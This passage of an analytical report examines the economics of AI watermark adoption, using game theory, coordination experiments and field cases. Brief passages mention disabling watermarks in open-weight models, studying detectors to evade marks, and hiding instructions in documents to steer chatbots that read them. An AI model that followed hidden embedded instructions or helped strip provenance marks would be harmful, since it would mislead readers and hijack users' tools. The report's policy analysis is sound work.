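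But companies probably don't report at random. Suppose they report 60 percent of harmless-looking faults and none of the embarrassing ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. The overall rate is still 30 percent, and 18 percent of all matching pairs become visible, twice as many as with random reporting. The database would seem to be working well, but every visible pair would concern a harmless-looking fault, and it would contain nothing about the embarrassing ones.

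Which companies report also matters. If the companies with 80 percent of all incidents report everything and the rest report nothing, 64 percent of matching pairs are visible. Some of those pairs occur inside one company, which could have spotted them without a shared database.

### Where the deceivers go

The watermark calculations so far have treated coverage as the same for all AI content. But people who want to deceive have a reason to choose tools that don't mark their output, and most other people have little reason to care. Because of this displacement, coverage is lower for harmful content than for AI content overall.

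Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 AI-made items are harmless and 100 are deceptive. Marks cover 90 percent of the harmless items but only 20 percent of the deceptive ones, since most deceivers have switched to tools that don't add marks. Overall coverage is 83 percent, but it is much lower for kinds of items where AI output is nearly always deceptive, such as videos of politicians confessing to crimes. If 30 percent of these videos are AI-made, a journalist who relied on the overall figure would think that a video with no detected mark had about a 7 percent chance of being fake. The true chance is about 26 percent, the same as if only a fifth of providers' output carried marks.

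High overall coverage can therefore make people too trusting in the cases where a mistake does the most harm. Susser and colleagues warn that casual readers may assume that any post without an AI label is real. Srinivasan gives elections and disasters as high-stakes examples, when people must decide quickly and deceivers can choose an unmarked model.

The amount of displacement depends on what others do with the marks. A user who posts AI-made songs loses nothing by leaving the mark in if the platform only counts marked items, but has a reason to switch to a tool that doesn't add marks if the platform removes marked songs or stops paying for them. So the uses of watermarks that need the most coverage, such as judging individual items, are also the ones that drive people away from tools that add marks.

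Varian's model of attackers and defenders gives a rough idea of who will make an effort. Each side weighs the burden of effort against what it stands to gain. If effort is less of a burden relative to the gain for the defender than for the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to do only enough to deter it. If the advantage is reversed, the attacker keeps trying and the defender has to make the greatest effort possible. A student with an essay due in the morning may give up at the first obstacle, but a gang running a profitable scam will not.

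### How good the unmarked tools are

Switching to a tool that doesn't watermark its output is attractive only if that tool is good. The obvious alternatives are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Srinivasan notes that when separate software adds the watermark, a user can disable it by deleting a few lines of code. Researchers have also tried training the model itself to add the watermark. Phan and colleagues describe one such method for open language models, PRO, but warn that further training or merging with another model can weaken such watermarks.

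Open-weight language models are now only months behind closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of the best open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. The leader, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

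These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for so easily. For displacement, though, the size of the gap matters less than whether an open model is good enough for the job. A model ten months behind the leaders can easily write a fake review or a scam email.

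Open image models are close too. In blind votes collected by mid-2026 for Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 1339 and the best open-weight system scored 1230. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means people would prefer the open system's picture about 35 percent of the time.

Newer releases have narrowed the gap further. In September, Alibaba released Qwen Image 2.1, which runs on a home graphics card and makes a picture in under 30 seconds. It beat Google's Nano Banana 2.0 on Alibaba's internal benchmarks, according to Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. In November, Nvidia published the weights of an image model that forms part of a larger system. The complete system beat GPT Image 2 on at least five tests and trailed it on two, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT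 Image 2* (2026). Nvidia's licence allows only non-commercial research and evaluation, but that won't stop a forger. The recommended setup uses four data-centre chips, so the Alibaba model is more practical for a casual forger.

### The careless majority

Defenders of watermarks can accept all this and reply that most people aren't trying to hide anything. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum, or fills a website with generated articles, will usually use the most convenient tool. Running an open model takes a suitable computer or a hosting service, and some knowledge of which model to choose. Srinivasan's modest goal of identifying most AI content depends on most people not going to that trouble.

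In the illustration with 83 percent overall coverage, a detector that catches 90 percent of marked items would flag 747 of the 1,000 AI-made items. That is enough to clean up training data or track the spread of AI content on a platform. Among the 100 deceptive items it would flag only 18, mostly the work of people who hadn't heard of the watermark or didn't bother to avoid it. Susser and colleagues count this as a benefit in its own right, because even an imperfect mark adds a little trouble, which may put off some people who would otherwise have posted something harmful.

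## Theory: free-riding and who has to move first

Coverage depends on companies choosing to mark their output, and a company may hold back for two reasons. It may want to free-ride, in which case it will stay out even if all the others mark. Or it may be willing to mark but afraid of being the only one. The second case is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to adopt if the others do, and not otherwise. People often confuse the two problems because both can leave an industry with no marks, but reassurance that others will mark solves only the second.

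### Five providers

In an invented example, five providers of equal size each decide whether to mark their output. Marking costs a provider 3 units of profit. A provider that marks also loses users worth 2 units for each of its four rivals that doesn't mark, or 8 if none of them do. Real providers also risk losing users this way. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put this risk first among the obstacles to text watermarking, because users who fear the label can switch to another provider or run an open model themselves.

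Suppose the common benefit is worth 10 to each provider if all five mark, and nothing otherwise. When all five mark, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7. A provider that stopped would destroy the benefit and end up with 0, so nobody stops. When nobody marks, each has 0, and a provider that started alone would end up with −3 − 8 = −11, so nobody starts. Marking by all and marking by none are therefore both stable, which makes this an assurance game.

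Now suppose the benefit is gradual, and each provider that marks adds 2 to everyone's benefit, whether or not they mark. Under full adoption, each provider still nets 7. But a provider that drops out now loses only 2 in benefit and saves 3 in costs, so it ends up with 8.

| Rivals that mark | Payoff from marking | Payoff from not marking | Penalty that would make marking pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 0 | Above 9 |
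| 1 | −5 | 2 | Above 7 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | Above 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | Above 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | Above 1 |

Everyone would be better off if all five providers marked than if none did, but each provider does better by not marking, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a provider that is certain its rivals will all mark still gains 1 by not marking. But the gain from not marking shrinks as more providers mark, because a provider that marks then has fewer unmarked rivals to lose users to.

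The shape of the production function therefore helps determine which problem an industry has. *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (Oliver and Marwell 2001) credits the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn with working this out. Accelerating functions create assurance games. Prisoner's dilemmas occur in a fairly small range of cases with linear functions. Decelerating functions create games of chicken, in which each party would do the work if nobody else did but would much rather leave it to someone else.

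These payoffs ignore the possibility that users who abandon a marker go to its rivals. If each unmarked rival gains the full 2 that the marker loses to it, a lone holdout gains 8 from the other four. In the gradual case, the penalty then has to be above 9 at every level of adoption. In the all-or-nothing case, the holdout gets 8 by staying out, which destroys the common benefit, and only 7 by joining, so even universal adoption is not stable in this case. Universal adoption remains stable if the holdout captures less than seven-eighths of what the others lose, which is possible because some users would switch to models they run themselves.

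### The price of going first

An assurance problem can be hard to solve even when every provider wants the same outcome. Suppose that the five have to decide at the same time in the all-or-nothing case, and that a provider thinks each rival will mark with probability *q*, independently of the others. Its expected payoff from marking is

10*q*⁴ − 3 − 8(1 − *q*)

which is positive only if *q* is above about 82 percent. A provider that is 75 percent sure of each rival will stay out, and if the others are equally unsure, they will too.

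If the providers decide one after another, in public and irreversibly, the problem disappears. The fifth will mark if the other four have, because a payoff of 7 is better than 0. The fourth can work this out and marks as well, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Deciding in sequence doesn't help in the gradual case, because the fifth provider always does better by staying out, even if every earlier provider has marked.

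Even in an assurance game, the first to move loses until the others follow. Suppose that the all-or-nothing payoffs are per quarter and that one more provider starts marking each quarter. The first provider loses 11, then 9, then 7, then 5, a total of 32, before it starts to earn 7 a quarter. It needs five quarters of full adoption to recover those losses. The fifth provider loses nothing, so each would prefer to be last, even if all five are sure that everyone will mark eventually.

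### Who can afford to start

Markus and the school of Oliver and Marwell largely agree that the first to act are those with unusually large resources or an unusually strong interest in the outcome. Oliver and Marwell use "critical mass" to mean these actors themselves, not a level of adoption. These early actors make it worthwhile for others to join when the production function is accelerating, meaning that each contribution adds more than the last, but mostly allow others to free-ride when it is decelerating.

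Unequal private gains can help adoption in the five-provider game. Suppose that each provider also gains privately from its own marks, by 6 on average. If all five gain exactly 6, nobody starts in the gradual case, because a provider needs a private gain of more than 9 to go first. If the gains are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the provider with the largest gain starts marking alone. The next provider then needs a gain of more than 7, so it follows, and so on until all five mark.

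It also matters who the early adopters are. According to the encyclopedia entry *Critical mass (sociodynamics)*, Markus proposed that it helps if the early users include people whom many others want to reach. Fulk and colleagues explain that Markus also expected universal access to be more likely where a few members hold most of the resources. But they add that resources can't substitute for participation when each member can contribute only a little. For example, a rich citizen who pays for more polling stations still can't cast other people's votes.

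The people who care most about a collective effort also need the power to advance it. In a model by Hyojoung Kim and Peter Bearman that Oliver and Marwell review, collective action occurs only if the most interested people tend to be the most central. This is a bad sign for watermarks, because the people who may care most about identifying AI output, such as teachers, editors and musicians, don't control the models that produce it.

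Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that enthusiasts should lead. Susanne Lohmann studied the Leipzig protests using data on their timing and size and on people's opinions. She argued that protest accelerated when moderates took part early, because onlookers learn more from moderates' participation about how widespread the discontent is. If AI companies read each other in the same way, a provider known for its caution might influence its rivals less by marking first than one known for putting growth ahead of everything else. Oliver and Marwell still believe that a small committed group usually starts collective action, but they concede that little data supports their models in detail.

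### Candidates

The largest providers have the most direct effect, because each can raise coverage by its whole share of AI output without anyone's permission. A large provider may also get some of the benefit, because marks help it keep its own output out of its training data, and training on too much AI-generated content makes models worse. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) notes that EU law can make social media companies liable for spreading content that poses risks to society, which also encourages large providers to mark such content and limit its spread. Google, which has both models and platforms, was marking Gemini's text before Anthropic and OpenAI announced text marks in 2026. But a large provider can't mark its rivals' output or make anyone check for marks.

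Platforms decide whether readers see a file's metadata, and they can run detectors on what people post, but they can't find marks that nobody embedded. Unlike AI companies, camera and phone makers can sign real photographs when people take them, but only on new or updated devices.

Large buyers can make marking a condition of a contract. In the gradual case, a contract worth more than 9 would persuade a provider to mark even if no rival did. Susser and colleagues expect companies that buy AI services to welcome marks, because they could then see how much their staff use the services. But a provider can mark one customer's output and no one else's, so such a contract raises overall coverage only if it also applies to the provider's other products.

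Of the possible first movers, only governments can require all the providers in a market to start on the same day. If the date is firm, no provider has to bear several quarters of losses for going first. However, a government can't easily enforce a requirement on models that people run at home, and a later government may reverse the policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for work on watermarking in 2023, and the Trump administration revoked the order in 2025.

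### Platforms or providers?

Providers have to move first on text. Text copied into a post carries no signed metadata, so a platform has nothing to look for until a provider adds a watermark. Even then, the platform needs access to that provider's detector.

Content Credentials are different, because each side's effort is worth more when the other has already acted. In the illustrative chain, platforms display half of the surviving records and readers notice 40 percent of those. If creators sign only 5 percent of files and platforms go from keeping 30 percent of the records to keeping all of them, the share of files whose credentials inform someone rises from 0.3 to 1 percent. If creators sign half of all files, the same change raises the share from 3 to 10 percent. Platforms can therefore argue, with some justification, that preserving records achieves little when so few exist, and camera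 makers can reply that signing files achieves little if platforms strip the signatures.

The case for starting with platforms is that one platform's decision helps everyone who signs files and carries little risk for the platform. Few people would leave a social network because it kept a record of how a picture was made, though some would have good reason to worry. The C2PA coalition's own assessment of possible harms includes tracking and unmasking people who create content. A photographer who signs files gets nothing for the effort if the platform strips the signatures. Platforms should therefore lose less than photographers by going first, even if little happens until others follow.

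But platforms may not want to. Susser and colleagues note that a music streaming service might save on licensing costs in the short term if listeners play AI-made songs, even if this damages its reputation in the long term. Platforms that penalise marked content also make it harder for providers to act, because more users then leave the provider, and its loss rises above 8. A company that owns both a generator and a platform can avoid some of this conflict by marking its own content and then preserving and displaying the marks, without waiting for other companies.

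### Marks for show

A provider can also pretend to move first. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, argue that without enforceable standards companies have good reason to choose symbolic watermarks, which are an easy way to look responsible but do little to help anyone identify AI output. Making a watermark useful to outsiders is riskier, because people can study a public detector to learn how to evade or forge the mark, and a restricted detector needs secure systems and access rules. A company that marks strictly while its rivals don't may lose users, and an expensive system may be wasted if the rules change after the next election.

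Suppose a token mark costs 1, drives no users away and adds nothing to the common benefit. In the gradual case, if none of its rivals mark properly, a provider gets −1 with a token mark and −9 with a real one. Even if all four rivals mark properly, it gets 7 either way. A regulator that can't tell token marks from real ones should therefore expect many token marks.

Telling them apart is possible but takes testing. Nemecek and colleagues applied Google's open text watermark and three of Meta's, for audio, images and video, to five samples of each kind, then made ordinary changes such as paraphrasing the text or altering the speed of the audio. For text and audio, the detectors found the mark in 9 of 10 originals but only 1 of 20 altered versions. For images and video, they found it in all 10 originals and 19 of 20 altered versions. The test was tiny, but the gap is wide enough to suggest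 that a law requiring marks to be robust "as far as this is technically feasible" could allow marks that differ greatly in robustness.

They propose technical standards, independent audits and penalties. A standard would set a minimum detection rate on a named set of tests, at a fixed, low rate of false alarms. Their draft scorecard gives its top mark for this to a watermark whose detector catches at least 95 percent of marked items with 1 percent false alarms, and 90 percent with 0.1 percent. Accredited laboratories would test systems before release, at intervals afterwards and after any failure. Using the same test every time wouldn't be enough, because systems can pass a test and still fail in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official laboratory test for years, until outsiders measured their emissions on the road. In the United States, government purchasing rules could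 create pressure to comply, as they already do for encryption products.

Nemecek and colleagues accept that all this would burden small companies and that marks robust enough to trace content could also help to trace people. They would therefore certify only marks that identify the model or provider, and would have audits paid for by companies that use AI in sensitive areas such as elections, rather than by developers of open models. They take most seriously the objection that labelling some misleading content makes people believe the rest, which they blame on unaudited, symbolic marks. This explanation is only partly convincing, because audits can improve the marks of participating companies but cannot stop deceivers who have moved to unmarked tools.

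### Marks that accuse nobody

Susser and colleagues argue that people would also resist marks less if the marks were used to measure a whole information system rather than to catch individuals. In one of their examples, employees might resist marks that let an employer monitor each of them, but have less reason to oppose a total for the whole company. They make the same point about people who use a social network's own image generator and pass off the pictures as their own work.

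The conflict remains when people generate content with one company's tool and post it elsewhere. AI companies gain little from evidence that their products are filling other people's websites, even if that evidence is only a total. Susser and colleagues expect them to resist such a scheme less strongly, though, and think record labels or regulators could push it through.

In the five-provider game, this argument means that no provider loses users by marking. A provider that starts alone in the all-or-nothing case then loses 3 instead of 11. In the gradual case, any penalty above 1 is enough to make marking worthwhile, however few rivals mark. Providers still have a reason to free-ride, since a provider that marks gives up 3 to gain only 2, but going first is no longer much worse than going last.

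This only works if users believe the promise. A university that can use a mark to count AI-written essays can also run the detector on one essay and accuse the student who submitted it. A provider can make the promise more credible by giving the detector only to approved researchers, but then teachers and editors can't use it. Users dislike marks because companies can use them to track people, yet Susser and colleagues suggest that the commercial value of this tracking might finally drive adoption, at least for images and video, which have room for a mark that identifies an account.

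### Comparing remedies

Conditional commitments, such as the all-or-nothing agreement in the school example, suit assurance problems best, because those who sign don't have to act if the others refuse. Someone has to arrange these commitments, and Oliver and Marwell's later models include an organiser who bears the cost of contacting people and tries to sign up those who can contribute most.

If the benefit is gradual, the agreement also has to stay binding after it takes effect, because each signatory could gain 1 by breaking it. If the agreement needs only four signatures, the four signatories get 3 each and the outsider gets 8, so every provider would prefer to be the outsider. Requiring all five signatures removes that temptation but gives every provider a veto.

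A mandate can deal with both problems if the penalty is large enough, and even a small penalty can help. With a penalty of 2 in the gradual case, no provider would mark alone, but none would leave if the other four were marking. This turns free-riding into an assurance problem, which a credible starting date may solve. Enforcement matters as much as the size of the fine. If a regulator catches only one offender in four, the fine has to be above 36 to make a provider mark alone, and above 4 to keep it marking when the other four do.

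Liu and colleagues present the case for mandates but don't want to rely on them. Supporters compare watermarks to seat belts and allergy labels, and point out that the harm from AI misuse is spread so widely that no company can make much money by preventing it. Liu and colleagues reply that laws are slow, differ between countries, and give people who want to evade detection a single target. The objection about delay is weaker now that the EU's marking rules apply, but the other two still hold.

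Benefits reserved for members discourage free-riding. In the gradual case, any benefit worth more than 1 that only marking companies receive is enough to keep the fifth provider in. Access to a shared detector might be enough, since companies could use it to filter their training data. It wouldn't start adoption, because there would be nothing to share until some companies had joined. Exclusion can also do harm. Liu and colleagues warn that restricting detectors to chosen parties raises questions of fairness and competition law. In the shared police database that Fulk and colleagues discuss, shutting out an agency that contributes nothing might be fair, but that agency could then blunder into another's operation and endanger officers. Likewise, a company that files no incident reports may be the one that most needs to read other companies' reports.

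Some benefits go to the adopter from the start. Liu and colleagues suggest that a provider could watermark text just to filter it out of its own training data, using a secret detector and without users noticing. This avoids most of the obstacles, but the public doesn't benefit until the company opens the detector, at which point users may start to leave. They also propose "in-context" watermarks, which require nothing new from the provider. A conference organiser hides an instruction in a paper, for example to favour words that begin with certain letters, and if a reviewer gives the paper to a chatbot, the pattern appears in the review. But attackers also use hidden instructions to hijack AI systems, so developers are trying to train their models to ignore them.

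Subsidies are most useful at the start. In the gradual case, a funder has to offer the first provider more than 9, but once all five are marking, slightly more than 1 each is enough to keep them marking. In the all-or-nothing case, a guarantee could be far cheaper. A government could promise that if fewer than five providers mark, it will cover the losses of those that do, so no provider would risk anything by marking. The guarantee costs nothing if all five mark, but if one refuses, the government owes 5 to each of the other four. Cross-subsidies can also work. In the early days of the telephone, higher charges for business and long-distance customers helped to pay for household connections.

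The sociologist Pamela Oliver argued in 1980 that rewards are more efficient when a few people can provide something for everyone, and punishments are more efficient when everyone has to take part. A reward goes to each person who cooperates, while a punishment is needed only for those who don't. Her argument favours subsidies for an incident database that a few large companies could fill, and penalties for watermarks that need nearly every provider. But funding either is also a collective problem, since each company that would benefit from a fund or an inspectorate would prefer the others to pay for it. Governments can solve this with taxes, while an industry body has to persuade its members to pay.

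## Laboratory experiments on tipping and coordination

Economists and sociologists have tested parts of this theory by paying volunteers to play coordination games, such as assurance games, in which each player does best by matching what the others do. Players have no reason to free-ride, because anyone who breaks away loses money. The experiments are therefore good evidence about the fear of acting alone, but weak evidence about companies that would hold back even if all their rivals had adopted a safety measure.

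### When the lowest effort counts

The standard experiment on weakest-link goods, where the lowest contribution determines the benefit to everyone, comes from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking to one another, and then learned the lowest level chosen. As Crawford (1991) explains in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, each student earned 60 cents a round, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents times their own. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. A student who chose 1 was sure of 70 cents, while a student who chose 7 earned only 10 cents if anyone else chose 1.

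Everyone would have earned the most if all had chosen 7, but within ten rounds 72 percent of the students had dropped to 1. The students understood the game, since 96 percent were choosing 7 by the fifth round when the experimenters made effort free. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84 percent fell to 1 within five rounds, so the period of nearly perfect cooperation didn't help the groups afterwards.

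Students who played with the same partner in every round did far better, and 90 percent of them reached 7 within seven rounds. Students who changed partners every round showed no clear trend. A small group was therefore not enough by itself, and having the same partner in the next round also seems to have mattered.

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the results of this and several later experiments with the same kind of game. By the fifth round, the groups looked like this:

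| Players in the group | Number of groups | Groups in which everyone chose 7 | Groups in which someone chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Coordination is much harder with three players than with two, and groups of six nearly always did badly. An industry with five large AI providers would fall between three and six.

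Crawford also describes a version in which pay depended on the group's median choice instead of its lowest, so one low choice did little damage. Groups of nine almost always settled at the median choice from their first round, without rising to the best outcome or falling to the worst. If companies behave similarly, uses of watermarks that can tolerate a few holdouts, such as filtering training data, should be easier to sustain than uses that need nearly every company to take part.

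### Adding members one at a time

Weber suspected that large firms manage to coordinate because most of them started small. He tested this with van Huyck and colleagues' game, but cut every payoff by 40 cents, so that a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 lost 30 cents. In each of the five groups that began with all 12 members, the lowest choice fell to 1.

Another 12 groups began with two players and grew to 12 over 22 rounds, almost always adding one person at a time. In nine of these groups, newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round. In the other three, newcomers waited in a separate room and knew nothing about how the group had played.

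Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers stayed at 7 as they grew to 12 players, which no group of that size had done before. Two more held steady, one at 5 and the other at 3. A sixth was at 4 when it reached 12 players but then dropped, and the last three had fallen to 1 by the time they reached that size. All three groups with uninformed newcomers were at 1 by the time they had eight members. The samples are small, and when Weber counted each group as a single observation, the advantage over groups that started large was only suggestive (*p* of about 0.1).

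In one of the groups that failed, the lowest choice happened to drop by 1 as new people joined. The players came to expect this, and several began lowering their own choices in advance. In a follow-up experiment, Weber let a "manager" set the pace of growth. All four managers added people too quickly at first, and coordination suffered. Two of them started again, added people more slowly, and reached 12 players with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

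Players can also manage group growth themselves. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), Yang, Xu and colleagues let people leave and merge groups in a game where larger groups could earn more. Most communities ended up with large groups that coordinated well. These grew from small "seed" groups whose members made the maximum effort and did not overreact when someone's effort briefly fell.

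An agreement between AI companies could start the same way, with two or three members and a public record for later entrants to read. But Weber's pairs earned the full 90 cents each as soon as both chose 7, whereas two companies that watermark their text get almost none of the benefit that depends on near-universal coverage. They therefore have less reason to continue while they wait for a third. Slow growth suits incident reporting better, because two companies can learn from each other's accidents straight away.

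### A temporary reward

Starting small doesn't help a large group that has already failed to coordinate. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) let groups fail on purpose, then tried to rescue them. The experiment had 58 simulated firms of four employees. Each employee chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours a week, losing 5 points for each of those hours and earning a bonus for every hour that all four worked hard.

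The bonus started at 6 points an hour. An employee who went from 0 to 10 hours could lose 50 points or gain 10, so the change was worthwhile on average only if the employee was about 94 percent sure that each of the other three would also work 10 hours. After ten rounds, 45 of the 58 firms had at least one employee working no hours.

Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus in 48 firms. Ten rounds later, the lowest effort in 33 of them was higher than before the increase. The other ten firms had the same pause in play but no bonus increase, and on average their lowest effort did not improve.

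A bigger raise was no better than a small one. Among the firms that had been stuck at zero, all four employees were working the full 40 hours by round 20 in 8 of the 14 firms with a new bonus of 8 or 10, and in 7 of the 24 with a bonus of 14. Yet to expect a gain from working the full hours, an employee had to be about 85 percent sure that each colleague would do the same at a bonus of 8, compared with 71 percent at 14. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the raise worked mainly as a signal to all four employees at once that it was worth trying again.

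Whether a firm recovered depended on how its employees responded to that signal. Firms did better when more employees immediately raised their hours by at least 20, while the number who made any increase made no clear difference. Letting employees see everyone's hours also helped. In a related experiment, Brandts and Cooper showed employees only the lowest number of hours anyone had chosen, and far fewer firms recovered.

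Brandts and Cooper later cut the bonus again in 19 firms, and the lowest effort stayed the same in 10 of them almost until the end of the experiment. When the bonus returned to 6, average performance fell sharply but stayed above its original level. Waiting 20 rounds instead of 10 before first raising the bonus made recovery only slightly harder.

This contrasts with the students in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, whose effort collapsed as soon as it cost money again. Their groups were about four times as large, and they normally saw only the lowest choice in their group. Announcing every choice in a few sessions seemed to make little difference, so group size is the more likely explanation. A short-lived subsidy for watermarking is therefore more likely to have a lasting effect with four or five providers than with dozens, provided that each prefers to keep watermarking when the others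 do.

### A committed minority

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied how a group abandons a convention that already works. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both partners the same photograph of a face, and each partner typed a name for it. Both earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

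Then planted participants, whom the others couldn't tell apart from ordinary players, started typing a different name and never stopped. In five groups they made up at most 21 percent of the total, and on average only 6 percent of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups they made up 25 to 31 percent, and 72 to 100 percent of the ordinary players ended up using the new name. One matched pair of groups differed by a single planted participant, and the new name caught on only in the group that had the extra one.

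Centola and colleagues had predicted this result with a simple model in which people type the name they have met most often in their last 12 or so encounters. Most players continue to meet mainly the old name, but occasionally someone meets several members of the minority in a short period and switches. Others may then pick up the new name from that person. If the minority is too small, these converts return to the old name before they can convert anyone else. In simulations of large populations, the minority had to make up about 24 percent of the population for the new name to take over.

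The critical mass needed to change a convention depends on the model's assumptions. In the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola and colleagues report simulations in which the minority has to be about 40 percent of the population when people remember their last 100 encounters. If people like the new name twice as much as the old one, less than 10 percent is enough.

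### Who volunteers to go first

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) let players decide whether going first was worth it, a decision that Centola and colleagues' planted participants did not face. The 1,020 participants formed 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In each round, players met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Over time, green became the more profitable choice for a growing share of players and eventually for all of them, and everyone knew this would happen. But two players who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was largest for people whose colour was rare in the group, so the first to switch paid the most.

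The critical mass in this game depends on *b*, the extra reward for choosing the colour you prefer, and *p*, the maximum penalty for a mismatch:

critical mass = 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*

The critical mass is 43 percent of the group if *b* is 14 percent of *p*, and 30 percent if *b* is 40 percent of *p*. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would change if the critical mass was below about 35 percent, but not if it was higher, because too few people would be willing to start.

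*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* reports that none of the six groups with a critical mass of 43 percent switched to green. The share choosing green never passed 20 percent, even when nearly everyone would have been better off with green. In 12 other groups, the experimenters lowered the critical mass, either to 30 percent by raising the reward or to 23 percent by cutting the penalty. Eleven of these groups switched.

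Two other remedies did not change the rewards or penalties. The experimenters gave some groups precise information about what most people preferred at each stage, and let others hold a non-binding poll once a clear majority was likely to prefer green. Ten of these 12 groups changed, although their critical mass was still 43 percent. AI companies that would watermark if their rivals did could try something similar by all saying so publicly at the same time.

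When players set the penalties themselves, five of six groups stayed stuck on blue. Supporters of blue chose high penalties for anyone who switched. Many players who wanted green then chose high penalties too, because a failed attempt at change lowered everyone's earnings. Andreoni and colleagues also found that harmful norms persisted when groups were smaller, got faster feedback, or offered first movers an extra reward. People who started a change tended to be more comfortable with risk and to dislike conformity.

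### Why 25 percent is not a target for AI companies

Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal value, so their result does not show that a quarter of AI companies could bring the rest along. Groups of about the same size got stuck under the incentives in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, which shows how much tipping depends on them.

The naming game was unusually easy to tip. Both names were equally good, and players risked only a mismatch by typing the new one. A provider that starts to watermark has to pay for the system and may lose users. Two players who typed the new name also earned their 10 cents whatever the other players did, but a missing mark doesn't become informative when only two companies mark their text. And the minority in the experiment had instructions to persist, while a company's shareholders may want it to stop watermarking.

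The players also had equal influence, so a quarter of them had a quarter of the group's influence. A quarter of AI companies, however, could produce most of the world's AI text or very little of it. In an industry with five large providers, it is also impossible for exactly a quarter of them to adopt a measure.

Rivalry is the biggest difference. Nobody in these experiments earned more because someone else had lost out by moving first, whereas a provider that doesn't mark may pick up the users that a marking rival loses. Neither a committed minority, slow growth nor a poll can tip providers that are in a prisoner's dilemma, as in the gradual version of the five-provider game. A temporary subsidy would work only while somebody paid it.

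If the providers are in an assurance game, the experiments are more useful, though they offer better guidance on methods than on the percentage needed for critical mass. Small groups did best when the same people met repeatedly and could see what each other member was doing. Newcomers needed to know the group's record before they joined. A modest incentive could restart a group that had failed, if it reached everyone at once and several members responded boldly.

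## Field evidence from earlier technologies that needed everyone

Good records exist of what happened to several older technologies that depended on widespread adoption, including video telephones, signed telephone calls and two internet security standards. Companies have to live with a technology for years while other people advertise it, subsidise it or make it compulsory, whereas players in a laboratory choose a number or a colour, collect a few dollars and leave.

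### Two video telephones in one company

In the early 1990s, employees of a large research company could choose between two video telephone systems, Cruiser and MTS. Kraut, Rice and colleagues followed both for about 18 months (*Varieties of Social Influence*, 1998). The systems ran on the same equipment and had nearly the same features. Employees could use both, but a Cruiser call could not reach someone running only MTS. Departments paid the bills, so price did not affect anyone's choice.

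Cruiser and MTS each started with about 18 users, mostly the system's developers and their close colleagues, and both grew at first. Cruiser then levelled off at about 80 users, while MTS declined until nobody used it, even though it had reached its first users about two months before Cruiser.

Kraut and colleagues divided the call records of 131 employees into 41 two-week periods. They tested whether the number of people using each of two rival systems, Cruiser and MTS, in one period predicted how many calls each employee made or received on it in the next. Differences between employees, such as how much email they got and how closely they worked with others, explained 7 percent of the variation in Cruiser use and 3 percent in MTS use. The number of people on each system explained a further 14 percent for Cruiser and 25 percent for MTS. Employees used a system more after it gained users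 and less after the other system gained users.

Use within an employee's own work group also mattered, but including it raised the share of variation explained by only about 2 percentage points for MTS and less than 1 for Cruiser. Interviewees still described their group as very important, and the total number of users probably already reflected some of the group's influence.

Each new user was both another person to call and a sign that coworkers approved of the system, and Kraut and colleagues could not separate these two effects. When about 60 people a week were using Cruiser, this success also led its developers to start broadcasting company seminars on it, which attracted more users.

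Many employees who joined late never tried MTS, so bad experiences with it don't explain why they stayed away. Kraut and colleagues suggest that Cruiser won because its team put more effort into advertising, recruitment and training, which may have brought in enough early users to decide the outcome. That effort also makes the statistics harder to interpret, because a recruitment drive could raise the number of users in one fortnight and the number of calls in the next, even if the extra users did not cause the extra calls.

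The contest between the two systems looks like the all-or-nothing pattern that Markus predicted, but the rest of the outcome does not. Cruiser thrived with about 80 users in a large company, and the trial's budget, not a lack of demand, kept it from growing further. A video telephone can be worth having if it reaches the few dozen people its owner works with.

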